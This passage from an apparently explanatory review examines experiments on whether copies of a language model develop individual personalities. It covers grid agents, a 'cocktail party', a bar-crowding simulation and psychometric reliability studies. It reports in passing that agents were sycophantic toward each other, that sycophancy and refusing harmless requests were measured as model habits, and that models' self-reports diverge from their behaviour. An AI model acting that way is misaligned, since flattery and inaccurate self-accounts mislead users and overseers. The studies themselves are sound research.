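| 4 | With agents 2 and 6 | Not stated | INFJ | ISTJ |
| 5 | Joined a cluster later | After joining | INFJ | ISTJ |
| 6 | With agents 2 and 4 | Not stated | INFJ | ESTJ |
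| 7 | Apparently none | Rarely | INFJ | ENTJ |
| 8 | Joined agents 0 and 1 | After joining | INFJ | ENTJ |
| 9 | First step only | Often | INTJ | ISFJ |

ENTJ is known as the commander type and ISTJ as the inspector type, which is supposed to be modest, practical and loyal. The researchers suggest that the agents may have divided into leaders and followers. But agents 3 and 7 also became ENTJ, although they seem to have had no one to lead, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The types come from the agents' answers to a questionnaire, and there is no independent evidence that any ENTJ agent led a group.

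Much of the change was also common to the agents. Nine of the ten agents started on the feeling side, and eight finished on the thinking side. Seven moved from intuition to sensing, and all ten stayed on the judging side. A shift that most agents make together is a change in the population's character, so only departures from it can count as individuality. Agents 0 and 1, for example, finished with types that differ in two letters, although they stayed close to each other and shared their changes of mood.

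The researchers found that agents of the same type gave different answers, and they infer that all ten had acquired different traits. That inference requires knowing how much one agent's answers would vary if it took the test twice. Several scores started near 50%, where a small change is enough to flip a letter of the type. The next section considers whether the spread of types exceeds chance.

### Changing how far messages travel

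Takata and colleagues then varied the message range from 0 to 25 squares in steps of five. At range 0, agents received no messages from each other, and at range 25 they received every message, because no two squares on the wrapping field are more than 25 squares apart.

The agents' drift up and to the right hardly changed with messaging range, but how often they stayed in place did. They rarely stayed when they could not exchange messages, often stayed when they could, and stayed somewhat less often at very wide ranges. The researchers think that limited information encourages agents to stop, and that broadcasts are less effective at keeping them in place. A simpler explanation may be that an agent with a short range has to stay near its partners to keep talking, while one that can hear the whole field gains nothing by standing still.

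Hashtags followed a similar pattern. They disappeared quickly at range 0, lasted longest when messages had a limited range, and hardly appeared when every agent received every message. Invented objects, by contrast, became more common as the range increased.

Messages also became more varied as the range increased. The researchers measured variety by how widely the messages scattered over the map of meanings, which doesn't separate differences between agents from changes of subject that all of them make together. They also found that messages on any one topic became more similar at wider ranges, so the added variety could come from agents discussing more subjects in nearly the same words, without becoming more distinct from one another.

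Agents' questionnaire answers fell into more personality types at the ranges where they could exchange messages than at range 0. ENTJ was the most common type at every range, including 0.

### Did the messages cause the differences?

The agents at range 0 are an isolation control because they lacked only messages. Names, positions and sampling were present in every condition, so they can't by themselves explain why agents that talked stayed more often and fell into more types. The comparison uses ten runs at each range, which makes it much better evidence than a single run. It shows that exchanging messages affects how these agents behave as a population, and it gives some support to the claim that messages increase the variety of their questionnaire results.

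The control also counts against the stronger reading of the experiment. Fresh Llama 2 agents tested almost uniformly as INFJ, but after a hundred steps without receiving any messages, the most common type was ENTJ. Agents evidently change considerably with only their own notes, so some of the personality change that the researchers attribute to communication in their detailed run would probably have happened without it. Estimating how much communication added would require subtracting the variety at range 0 from the variety at range 5, but the researchers report neither this calculation nor a statistical test of the difference.

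The number of types is also a crude measure. Each range has one pie chart, which presumably pools the hundred agents from ten runs. More types in the pool could mean that agents within each group became more varied, or that each group converged on its own type, in which case conversation would have made its members more alike. Counting the types within each run and averaging the counts would separate the two explanations.

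An agent at range 0 reads "No Messages" a hundred times, while an agent that receives messages reads a stream of new text about caves and alliances. Perhaps any varied text would have had the same effect as these messages. A stricter control would give each solitary agent recorded messages from a different run, so that it read just as much but no other agent responded to what it wrote. If the solitary agents became as varied as the interacting ones, the cause would be reading, and agents would not need to respond to each other to develop differences.

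*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* also contrasts personality differentiation through interaction with "a sensitivity to initial conditions like in dynamical systems". One detailed run cannot support that contrast. The agents' names and coordinates differed from the first prompt, and Angluin's argument implies that interaction could not have differentiated the agents without some such difference or a random draw. A natural test is to rerun the simulation with the same names and coordinates but new random draws. If agent 0 became ESFJ and agent 9 stood still every time, their starting conditions would explain much of the result, whereas chance and conversation would be the better explanation if these traits appeared in different agents each time. Swapping two agents' names at the start would also be informative.

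It remains unknown whether the differences between agents persist, because nobody moved an agent into a new group at the end, gave it an unrelated task, or repeated the questionnaire later in the same run.

Some people doubt that "personality" is the right word. In Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows*, the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal calls it "a patterned profile created using training data" that developers can easily modify. His comment may not be about this experiment alone, because the article credits the work to another university and describes tests based on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which the Tokyo group did not use. The prevalence of ENTJ at every range fits his view, since it suggests the model's training made some profiles much easier to reach than others. But training can't explain why agent 0 and agent 1 ended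 up as different types, because they had the same training.

### Ten agents at a cocktail party

Earlier in 2024, Lai, Potter and colleagues set up a "cocktail party" in which ten agents mixed freely, without a grid (*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at temperature 1 and began identical except for their names, L1 to L10. They had no role, goal, character or location, and their instructions allowed them to talk about any topic.

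The party lasted 30 rounds. In each round, an agent could invite another to chat, then accept or decline the invitations it had received, and then talk one-to-one until somebody left. The agents had much more detailed memories than the Tokyo agents because they kept past conversations in the context window instead of only a short summary.

Over time, the agents talked to a narrower range of partners. Lai and colleagues divided the number of different partners an agent had talked to by its total number of conversations, over a moving window of ten rounds. This ratio fell by 0.006 per round, or about 0.12 between the first window and the last. The same ratio for invitations fell by 0.010 per round. A few clusters of familiar partners formed, as happens when each choice makes the same choice more likely later. One conversation gives the model something to refer to in the next. In a surviving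 exchange, for example, L3 starts by welcoming L5 back and recalling what they had recently discussed.

The topics of conversation also changed. Conversations between pairs that talked more than five times moved steadily away from the average conversation at the party, while those between less familiar pairs moved towards it. Lai and colleagues interpret this as the agents developing distinct perspectives and "subjectivities".

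However, the pairs became distinct, rather than the individual agents. Both members of a pair share a favourite subject, but either may talk about something else with another partner. In their exchange, L3 and L5 discuss souls, mystery and human dignity while praising each other's wisdom in the same ornate style, and a reader would be unlikely to notice if their names were swapped. The researchers found the conversations exclusively positive and even sycophantic. The simulation also had no isolation control for the drift in topics, so an agent writing alone for 30 rounds might have drifted just as far.

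The researchers repeated the party with a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, and describe the results as consistent. The agents again narrowed their circles, but they talked to more partners overall, and only L6 and L9 formed a tight group. With Claude 2.1, the conversations of unfamiliar pairs had moved towards the average. Now they moved away from it, at half the speed of those of familiar pairs. The agents' memory also differed, because longer conversations filled the context window and the program had to discard the oldest ones.

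### From the party to a game

Unlike the Tokyo group, Lai and colleagues gave their agents new tasks after the party. One was a public goods game. Two players start with $100 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which grows by 30% before the players split it equally. A player gets back only 65 cents of each dollar it puts in, so a selfish player contributes nothing, but the two earn the most in total if both contribute everything.

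Fresh Claude 2.1 agents contributed $72.50 on average. L1 and L10, which had talked often at the party, contributed $87.80, and L1 and L6, which had never talked to each other, contributed $97. Something from the party therefore carried over to a different task, even with an unfamiliar partner, which is evidence that conversation can change how an agent acts outside the conversation.

It is weaker evidence of individuality, because the party made its guests more generous in general, so they differed from agents that had not been there but not necessarily from one another. The only hint of a difference among the guests is the gap of about $9 between the two pairs. Lai and colleagues suggest that agent-specific personalities could explain the gap and leave the question to larger simulations. L1 was in both pairs, and every game drew on the history of the same party, so repeating the games could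 not show whether another party would have produced the same gap.

The party also seemed to make agents more resilient. After meeting a player that contributed nothing, fresh agents cut their next contribution by $38.50, while two groups of party guests cut theirs by $20.25 and $13.25. With Claude 3 Opus this advantage disappeared, as fresh agents cut their contributions by $26 and guests by $25.25. A smaller effect remained when agents later played against a player that had met the non-contributor. Fresh agents then gave $27.35 less, and guests gave $10.50 less.

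In a second task, agents wrote sentences that had to include seven given words, such as "moonlight", "enigma" and "journey". Lai and colleagues measured how much the sentences varied in meaning. The variance was 0.078 for an agent working alone, 0.091 for guests who chose their own partners, and 0.110 for guests assigned to the agents they had talked to least. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.254), but the difference between the first and third was significant.

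This result is consistent with guests with separate histories bringing different ideas, but brainstorming could also explain it, since the guests had brainstormed with a partner before they answered and the lone agent had not. To show that the guests' histories mattered, the experiment would need a comparison with pairs of fresh agents that brainstormed in the same way. With Claude 3 Opus, pairing distant agents did not increase variety, perhaps because almost all of them had already met.

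### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Tokyo experiment with a 2025 or 2026 model, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The gap is significant because Llama 2 is more than three years old, and Lai and colleagues' results changed noticeably between two models released within months of each other.

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026), a preprint from September 2026, starts with five identical agents and tests whether feedback within each agent leads them to diverge. Each agent has a table of probabilities for moving between four states: calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. It also has a set of needs that changes by small random steps. When an agent's current state fits its needs, the program makes that state more likely. Over 600 steps, the agents settled into different dominant states, with an average of about three distinct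 states per group of five. Agents without this feedback never settled into a dominant state.

The language model plays no part in this. It receives a finished profile afterwards and describes it in the first person, so the profile is a persona generated by a random process. The agents don't influence one another in the simulation. Each one keeps a running average of the group's behaviour, but the formula that updates its preferences does not use that average. Liu's simulation is therefore close to a set of separate urns.

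There is somewhat better evidence that agents settle on preferred partners. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* reports ten runs in which fifty agents could act as they liked. In every run, the agents mixed widely at first and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. But the agents had assigned personas, so the experiment cannot show that identical agents would pair off as reliably.

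In *OpenLife*, a later and much looser experiment, the three Tokyo researchers and their colleagues (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with long-term memories, budgets and access to services such as the chat platform Discord. They measured individuality by how much closer in meaning each agent's texts were to its own other texts than to those of the other agents. The score stayed near zero in Discord conversations, but in texts the agents wrote without being prompted by a message, it rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May and then remained well above its starting level.

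This contrast resembles the one between messages and summaries on the grid. In both cases, agents sound alike when they interact and differ when they are on their own. Masumori and colleagues caution that the score reflects each agent's concerns and actions, not a stable personality. They also rewrote the agents' instructions during the run. The six agents used four different models or model families, so they were never identical.

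Two of the six agents, sami and uro, shared a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sami wrote essays and published a book of them, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. This is only an anecdote, because they had different histories on a live network. Still, a score for that pair alone would have been more relevant to whether identical agents develop distinct individualities than the published score for all six.

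## Whether personality tests and other measures can show individuality

### Five types among ten agents

Five Myers–Briggs types among ten agents may look like a varied group, but ten agents answering at random would do about as well. Takata and colleagues report that three of the four scales stood near 50% before the run, and all ten agents finished with the same fourth letter, J. Suppose a fair coin decided each of the other three letters. There would then be eight possible types, and any given type would be missing from the group with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.26. The expected number of different types is

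8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) ≈ 5.9

Ten coin-flipping agents would show five types or fewer about 32% of the time, so a count of five is unremarkable.

The agents leaned the same way on two of the scales, so fair coins are not quite the right comparison. At the end, five of the ten were extraverted, seven were sensing and eight were thinking. If every agent had a 50% chance of being extraverted, a 70% chance of being sensing and an 80% chance of being thinking, the expected number of types would be 4.9. These percentages come from the result itself, so the calculation can't test anything, but it shows that ten agents with the same tendencies could have produced five types.

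Random sampling had almost no effect on the agents' first answers. Before the run, agents 0 to 7 gave identical answers to all 93 questions. If each answer had even a 1% chance of differing from the usual one, all eight agents would give only the usual answers less than once in a thousand tests. By step 100, each agent's prompt contained its own notes and a new position, so the changes in their answers must have come at least partly from the changed prompts. The notes may also have made the model less certain of its answers, in which case sampling would have mattered more at the end than at the start. Testing each agent several times would have shown whether this happened.

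Even if the notes affected the test results, their social content may not be the reason. The experiment lacks a comparison in which fresh agents receive equally long memory text with no social content, such as ten different descriptions of a landscape. If those agents also fell into five types, that would indicate that any change of text can change the assigned type when a score is near 50%. If they all came out as one type, there would be good reason to think that the content of the Tokyo agents' notes mattered. The runs without messages only partly replace this comparison, because those agents also had much less varied text to read.

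### How steady the answers are

Current models give very similar answers when the prompt stays the same. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), LLMs stood in for survey respondents and answered the same questions 20 times for each respondent. The five most consistent models scored 0.92 or 0.93 on a measure of agreement between repeats, compared with 0.78 in published studies of people who took a test twice. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports that 30% of its combinations of question and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs.

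Single answers from a model with no assigned character are less reliable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tested 50 models. When the models answered three of the questions twice with identical prompts, the two answers matched only 70.5% of the time. But each model's average over 35 repeated questions was more stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between the two occasions. An average over many questions is thus a much better measure than one answer. A four-letter type loses much of that advantage because it records only which side of 50% the average fell on.

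Small changes to a questionnaire can change its results even without random sampling. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave open models the same questions in 250 random orders at temperature 0. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The order mattered only when the model could see its earlier answers. Each answer then became part of the prompt for the next question, so a questionnaire can make two copies of a model diverge, as an agent's notes can, before either has interacted with another agent.

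Earlier conversation can also make a model's answers more consistent. When Tosato and colleagues reworded the questions, keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights and less variable in the four larger ones. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that history made the seven models it tested more consistent. The Tokyo agents' model, which Tosato and colleagues did not test, has 7 billion weights, within the range where history tended to make answers more variable.

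A newer model would not necessarily solve the problem. Many recent agents write out their reasoning before they act, and Tosato and colleagues found that models generally gave more variable answers when they reasoned this way first, apparently because they produced a different justification each time.

Scores also depend on the situation that the prompt describes. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) before and after telling models, for example, that they were in a bar or had just lost a job. When the location changed, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score (maximum 60) typically fell by about 2 points, but it fell by nearly 20 in several locations when the same model ran inside AutoGen, a program for building agents. The program around a model can therefore cause a large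 difference in test scores, even when the model is the same and there is no social history.

Yu and colleagues told the models to take the situation into account, so some of these shifts may be sensible answers about how a person would feel in that situation. The Tokyo questionnaire has the same problem, because the answers may reflect an agent's situation more than the agent itself. An agent whose notes describe an alliance of treasure hunters has good reason to give more commanding answers than one whose notes describe an empty field.

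### What agents say and what they do

Models' self-reports can differ from their behaviour even when both are fairly stable. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a questionnaire about symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some runs used personas with low, moderate or high ADHD, and others used no persona. Each model also wrote a story about a working day, and three LLM raters scored it without seeing the persona. Without a persona, the models rated themselves 14.7 out of 36 on average, while the raters gave their stories 2.2.

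In the runs without a persona, scores also varied between fresh copies of the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. Fifty copies of DeepSeek that had never interacted with anyone would seem to be a diverse population if each took the questionnaire once. An experimenter who tested them only after a conversation could easily attribute that diversity to the conversation.

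In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reported scores of models with the high-ADHD persona rose by only 0.2 points, while the scores given by LLM raters fell by 3.5. A self-report questionnaire alone would not have shown this change. On a sample of 20 stories, the LLM raters' average scores agreed closely with those of five psychologists. Self-reports are not always so steady in conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* found that they rose during a neutral dialogue in four of five models.

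Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, checked whether questionnaire scores predict a model's behaviour. Twelve models answered questions about the Big Five and self-regulation, then took tests of risk-taking, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with the user). Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy.

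The Big Five may be too broad for this purpose, since they predict specific actions only weakly in people too. The same group tested this objection a year later in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the specific task that followed, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.40, excluding the test of implicit bias. That is about as high as in people, while the Big Five still predicted almost nothing.

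Much of this success depended on the model being able to read its own answers. When the task took place in a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while honesty's fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a positive overall relationship. Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the behaviour itself between the two arrangements and found that implicit bias was almost perfectly consistent, with a correlation of 0.98, but sycophancy was not consistent at all.

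Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the stability of implicit bias to training. Copies of a model share their training, so a tendency of this kind would make them alike, which is a problem for the idea that copies develop individual characters. Sycophancy could more easily vary between copies because it responds to context, but for the same reason it may not last. If an agent has a memory, though, and its notes keep a sentence such as "I prefer to check before agreeing", it will read that sentence again in later tasks, and the self-description could have a lasting influence on what it does.

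Writing questions specifically for LLMs doesn't solve the problem either. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that LLMs actually have, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered all of them 30 times. The answers formed five highly reliable scales, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' writing was only 0.09. Self-reported caution had a correlation of −0.14 with rated caution, even though the raters' scores for caution were the most reliable of the five. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

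Contreras also found a risk in using LLMs as judges. On a scale of how well models adapt to and engage with a user, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A study that checked its questionnaire only against LLM judges could therefore conclude that the questionnaire worked even if it agreed little with people's ratings.

These results come from comparing different models, or one model under different settings, and nobody has shown that they hold for copies with different memories. But copies presumably differ less than models from 17 developers do, so a questionnaire that can barely rank those models by their behaviour is unlikely to rank copies any better.

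### Repeatability and shuffled labels

Repeatability measures whether differences belong to individuals. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, a review of research on animals, gives the usual formula:

R = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between individuals, and V_within is the variance in each individual's behaviour from one occasion to the next. R is near 1 if individuals differ a lot and each is consistent, and near 0 if an individual's behaviour differs as much between occasions as it does from the behaviour of others.

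Suppose two groups of three agents take the same test on three occasions. The test scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how often it shares information.

| Group | Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| First | B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| First | C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Second | D | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | E | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Second | F | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

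In the first group, C always shares most and A never shares more than B, while in the second group the order keeps changing. Yet both groups have scores of 2, 6 and 7 after one test, and the same nine scores overall.

In the first group, each agent's scores have a variance of 1, so V_within is 1. The three averages have a variance of 4. Even if the agents were the same, averages of three scores would differ by chance, with a variance of about 1/3. Subtracting this from 4 leaves 3.67 for V_between, so R is 3.67/4.67, or 0.79. In the second group, the averages are equal and R is 0.

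A shuffled-label test checks whether chance could easily produce such a result. The experimenter divides the nine scores into three sets of three, ignoring which agent produced them, and calculates R again. Of the 280 ways to do this, only four, including the real one, give an R as high as 0.79, so the probability of doing so well by chance is 4/280, or about 1.4%. With more agents, a computer can try several thousand random shuffles instead of all of them. If all the agents tend to score higher on later tests, the experimenter should shuffle scores only within each test, to preserve that shared change.

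LLM agents can easily show high repeatability. At temperature 0, an agent with unchanged notes will normally give the same answers every time, so V_within is 0. Any difference between the agents, however trivial, then makes R equal to 1. Agents 8 and 9 in Tokyo, which gave a few unusual answers before the run, might have looked like perfectly consistent individuals on such a test. The repeats need to vary the order and wording of the questions, and the agent should have new experiences in between.

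The interval between measurements matters for animals too. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* criticizes most studies for measuring each animal only twice, often within a short time. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, the repeatability of how far young cod swam in an open tank was 0.80 and 0.56 over short intervals, but only 0.48 and 0.36 over long ones. For an LLM agent, an interval is long if the agent has rewritten or added to most of its notes, however little time has passed.

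### Guessing who wrote what

Another way to look for individuality is to see whether an observer can tell the agents apart. Jiang and Lu (2021), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, used this idea to make agents different. Their agents learned by reinforcement, which means that they tried actions and came to favour those that earned rewards. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, looked at what an agent observed and estimated which agent it was. Each agent received its ordinary reward plus a bonus that depended on how much probability the classifier gave to the right agent:

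reward = task reward + α · p(i | o)

Here *o* is the observation, *i* is the agent that made it, and α sets the size of the bonus. When an agent visited places the others did not, it became easier to recognise and earned a larger bonus, which encouraged it to return. As the agents' habits diverged, the classifier improved and the bonus became a stronger signal.

For LLM agents, an experimenter could use the classifier without the bonus, since the aim is to detect differences, not create them. The classifier would train on messages from the first half of a run and predict which agent wrote each message in the second half. With ten equally talkative agents, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy well above that would show that something about each agent had lasted.

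This test is weak because the classifier will use any available clue. It could identify agent 0 from the hashtag "#agent0", or an agent from its coordinates or its talk of caves. Removing names and places would help, but an agent's favourite topic may still come from its neighbours. A better test would give every agent the same new task, such as advising a stranger on a dispute, and have the classifier identify which agent wrote each answer. The experimenter should also train the classifier on shuffled names to check that its accuracy falls to chance.

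Even then, a high score doesn't show what the difference is. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes classifiers that could separate real survey respondents from simulated ones almost perfectly, with a median score of 0.992 across 37 models, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier might recognise an agent by its frequent use of exclamation marks, a lasting but very minor difference.

### Comparing agents in the same situation

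Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) designed a measure called System Neural Diversity for groups of learning agents, such as simulated robots. It compares what different agents would do if they were all in the same situation. An agent's policy gives a probability for each action in a situation. The measure takes the distance between two agents' policies in one situation, then averages it over many situations and all pairs of agents:

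SND = average of d(π_i(o), π_j(o)) over all pairs *i*, *j* and all situations *o*

The symbol π_i(o) stands for agent *i*'s action probabilities in situation *o*, and *d* is the distance between two sets of probabilities. Bettini and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how different the actions are, so steering slightly left is closer to going straight than to turning round. For choices with no such order, total variation distance would work. If three agents share a secret with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the pairwise distances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and their average is 0.4, whereas agents with identical policies score 0.

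This would deal with one of the main problems in the Tokyo experiment, where agents stood in different places and received different messages. The experimenter could pause the run, show every agent the same set of new situations along with its own notes, and compare the agents' probabilities for each choice. Differences in circumstances would then affect the score only through the notes. If the model is open and each choice is a single token, the experimenter can read these probabilities directly.

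With a closed model, the experimenter has to estimate an agent's answer probabilities by asking many times, and sampling error makes identical agents appear different. If two identical agents each have a 50% chance of sharing and answer 20 times, their estimated probabilities will differ by about 0.13 on average. With 500 answers each, the average difference falls to about 0.025. A useful baseline is the difference between two batches of answers from the same agent.

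A single average also may not show which agents differ from each other. The average is 0.2 if nine agents are identical and the tenth always does something else, but it is also 0.2 if each of the ten agents differs from every other by 0.2. The full table of distances would distinguish these cases, and measuring the distances again later would show whether the same agents were still far apart.

### What a convincing study would measure

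A convincing study would first measure the noise. Before any agent sends a message, each should take the same tests perhaps 20 times, with the questions reordered and reworded. Other fresh agents should take the tests with neutral notes as long as those the talking agents will eventually have. These results would show how much scores are likely to vary because of names, sampling and added text of any kind.

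The main measure should be behaviour. An agent could divide money with a stranger, decide whether to correct a confident user, or choose between a safe and a risky plan, and the experimenter could count its choices. A questionnaire would still help check whether an agent's description of itself matches those choices. If the study needs ratings of the agents' writing, at least some should come from people who don't know which agent wrote what.

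Each agent should repeat the tasks at several points in the run and again among new partners. Researchers should test saved copies of the agents, so that answering does not add to the notes the original agents keep using.

One run of ten agents would not be enough. Repeatability is hard to estimate precisely. In the cod study, for example, the estimate of 0.36 had a 95% uncertainty interval of 0.02 to 0.62. Agents in the same run also read one another's messages, so ten of them are not ten independent cases. The study would need many separate runs, both with and without messages, and would have to separate the variation between runs, between agents in the same run, and within each agent over time. The variance between runs will grow if conversation gives each group its own culture, while the variance between agents in the same run will grow if conversation makes the members of a group differ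 from one another.

The researchers should compare the variance between agents, as well as the repeatability, in talking and isolated agents. Suppose conversation reduces the variance within each agent from 1 to 0.25 but leaves the variance between agents at 0.5. Repeatability would double from 0.33 to 0.67 because each agent had become more consistent, even though the agents differed from one another no more than before.

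## Experiments in which agents share a resource or divide work

Sharing a resource or dividing work seems more likely than free conversation to make copies of a model behave differently, because identical behaviour can be harmless in conversation but fails in these situations. Suppose twenty agents would enjoy a bar only with fewer than twelve inside. If all twenty reason in the same way, either they all go and find it too crowded, or they all stay away and leave it empty. A similar problem arises when a job has several parts and every agent starts on the same one.

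The bar puzzle comes from a 1994 paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur. It is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that was lively on Thursdays, when there was Irish music.

However, the agents don't need different dispositions to share the bar's limited space, even though they have to act differently on any one night. Eleven regulars could go every night while the other nine agents never went, or all twenty could take turns, each going on eleven nights out of twenty. Attendance would be eleven either way, but the repeatability of going out would be 1 with the regulars and 0 with the turns. If each agent instead went with probability 0.55, average attendance would again be eleven, although the bar would be crowded on about 41% of nights.

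*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites theoretical work by Whitehead, which predicts that agents learning from rewards will sort themselves into those that regularly go to the bar and those that regularly stay away. An agent that happens to have a good evening becomes more likely to go back, as in Pólya's urn, though an LLM agent would need notes or a record of past evenings for this to happen.

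### Twenty agents and a crowded bar

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* set the problem on a field like the one in the earlier Tokyo experiment. Twenty GPT-4o agents, run at a temperature of 0.7, started on random squares around a bar measuring 10 squares by 10. The bar became uncomfortable once it held 12 of them. Instead of deciding once a week whether to go, the agents could walk in and out for 1,000 steps. The researchers ran the simulation ten times.

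The prompt set no task. It mentioned a bar and indicated whether the agent was inside and, if so, whether it was comfortable. It gave no figure for the limit, and agents could not see how many others were in the bar. They could message any agent within five squares if both were inside or both were outside. Each agent's memory was a note of at most 280 characters that it rewrote at every step, so any lasting difference between agents had to fit into two or three sentences.

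Most agents headed for the bar, although nobody had told them to want to go. In all ten runs, attendance climbed and then settled slightly above the limit. In the run described most fully, some agents gathered outside, many of them went in later, and a few were still outside at the end. The researchers take this as a sign of individuality and suggest that the agents outside had formed groups and wanted to wait for one another. If so, an agent's position among its neighbours may explain its behaviour, and we need not suppose that it had become a different sort of agent.

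The agents responded to crowding. Those inside the bar stayed where they were on 76.5% of steps when it was comfortable and on 42.4% when it was not. Any copy of the model might do the same after reading that the bar was too full.

The figures for agents outside the bar are harder to explain. They stayed put on 39.0% of steps when the bar had room and 81.2% when it was crowded, yet the prompt didn't tell them whether it was crowded, and no messages reached them from inside. They could have heard about the crowd from an agent that had just left, or remembered it from their own visit. Alternatively, the agents keenest to enter may have already gone in by the time the bar filled up, leaving outside those already inclined to stand still. The percentages pool all the agents, so they can't distinguish a change in each agent's behaviour from a change in which agents were outside.

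### The agent that made room

The best-known agent in these runs is Agent 18. According to the researchers, most agents pursued their own enjoyment, but Agent 18 consistently left when the bar became crowded. It wrote, "I will move to (6, 0) to create more space," referring to a square just outside the bar.

The evidence for altruism is mostly that explanation, since an agent that cared only about its own comfort would also leave a crowded bar. Agent 18 may have behaved unusually too, but the researchers describe it in only one run and don't report how often it left compared with the other nineteen agents. Even among identical agents, one can leave much more often than the average by chance. Suppose the bar filled up ten times and each of twenty identical agents had a 20% chance of leaving each time. The average agent would leave twice, but there would be about an even chance that at least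 one agent left five times or more. An observer who noticed that agent afterwards might well call it altruistic.

An accident like this could have become a habit if Agent 18 wrote in its note that it was making room for others and kept copying that sentence into later notes. Checking its notes could settle whether this happened.

In an extra run with a different starting arrangement, whole subgroups discussed the crowding and left together, which made the bar comfortable for those who remained. Nobody needed to be the altruist, so the same model can solve the same problem with or without one.

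### Who stayed in the crowd

A comparison over all ten runs gives somewhat firmer evidence that an agent's past affected its behavior. The researchers looked at the agents inside each bar at the step when it first became crowded. Those that stayed for at least the next 50 steps had already been there significantly longer than those that left (p < 0.01). The researchers call this inertia and suggest that agents are reluctant to leave a place where they have invested time.

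At least two other explanations would fit the same result. First, agents move one square at a time, so a recent arrival is probably still near the edge, where a few steps may take it outside. However, agents deep inside a crowded bar headed outwards more decidedly than those near the boundary, which counts against this explanation. Second, and more relevant to individuality, some agents may already have been more inclined to stay. They would then have been in the bar longer before it filled up and more likely to remain afterwards. Watching the same agents fill and empty the bar several times would help to separate these explanations, because an agent with a lasting inclination to stay should do so even when it has only just arrived.

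The messages are evidence against fixed characters. Agents on their way to the bar wrote invitations, groups waiting outside wrote announcements, and agents inside wrote enthusiastic messages. The same agent wrote all three types at different steps. The researchers describe this as adaptation to the situation "rather than fixed roles", which is a little hard to reconcile with their account of Agent 18.

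They also say that the agents' notes remained more individual than their messages, as in the 2024 experiment. The evidence is a map of the notes by meaning, but its colours mark the step at which each note was written, not which agent wrote it. The map therefore shows that the notes varied, but not whether notes by the same agent were similar.

Much of the sociable behaviour evidently came from training. All copies share these habits, and the word "bar" in the prompt triggered them. When the researchers changed only that word, to "library", the agents stopped gathering before they went in and mostly entered one by one. "Together" was prominent in the messages about the bar and much less so in those about the library.

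*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* attributes the agents' individuality to communication, but the experiment had no control condition with isolated agents to test this.

### A sum that identical guesses cannot reach

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a task in which agents cannot talk to each other. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. Each agent sees its own earlier guesses but not the others', and it does not know how many others there are.

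Suppose the target is 253. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. Identical agents can go back and forth forever, because their totals are always multiples of ten. They could reach 253 if seven of them guessed 25 and three guessed 26. In earlier experiments by other researchers, groups of people reliably solved the task by falling into specialised, complementary roles.

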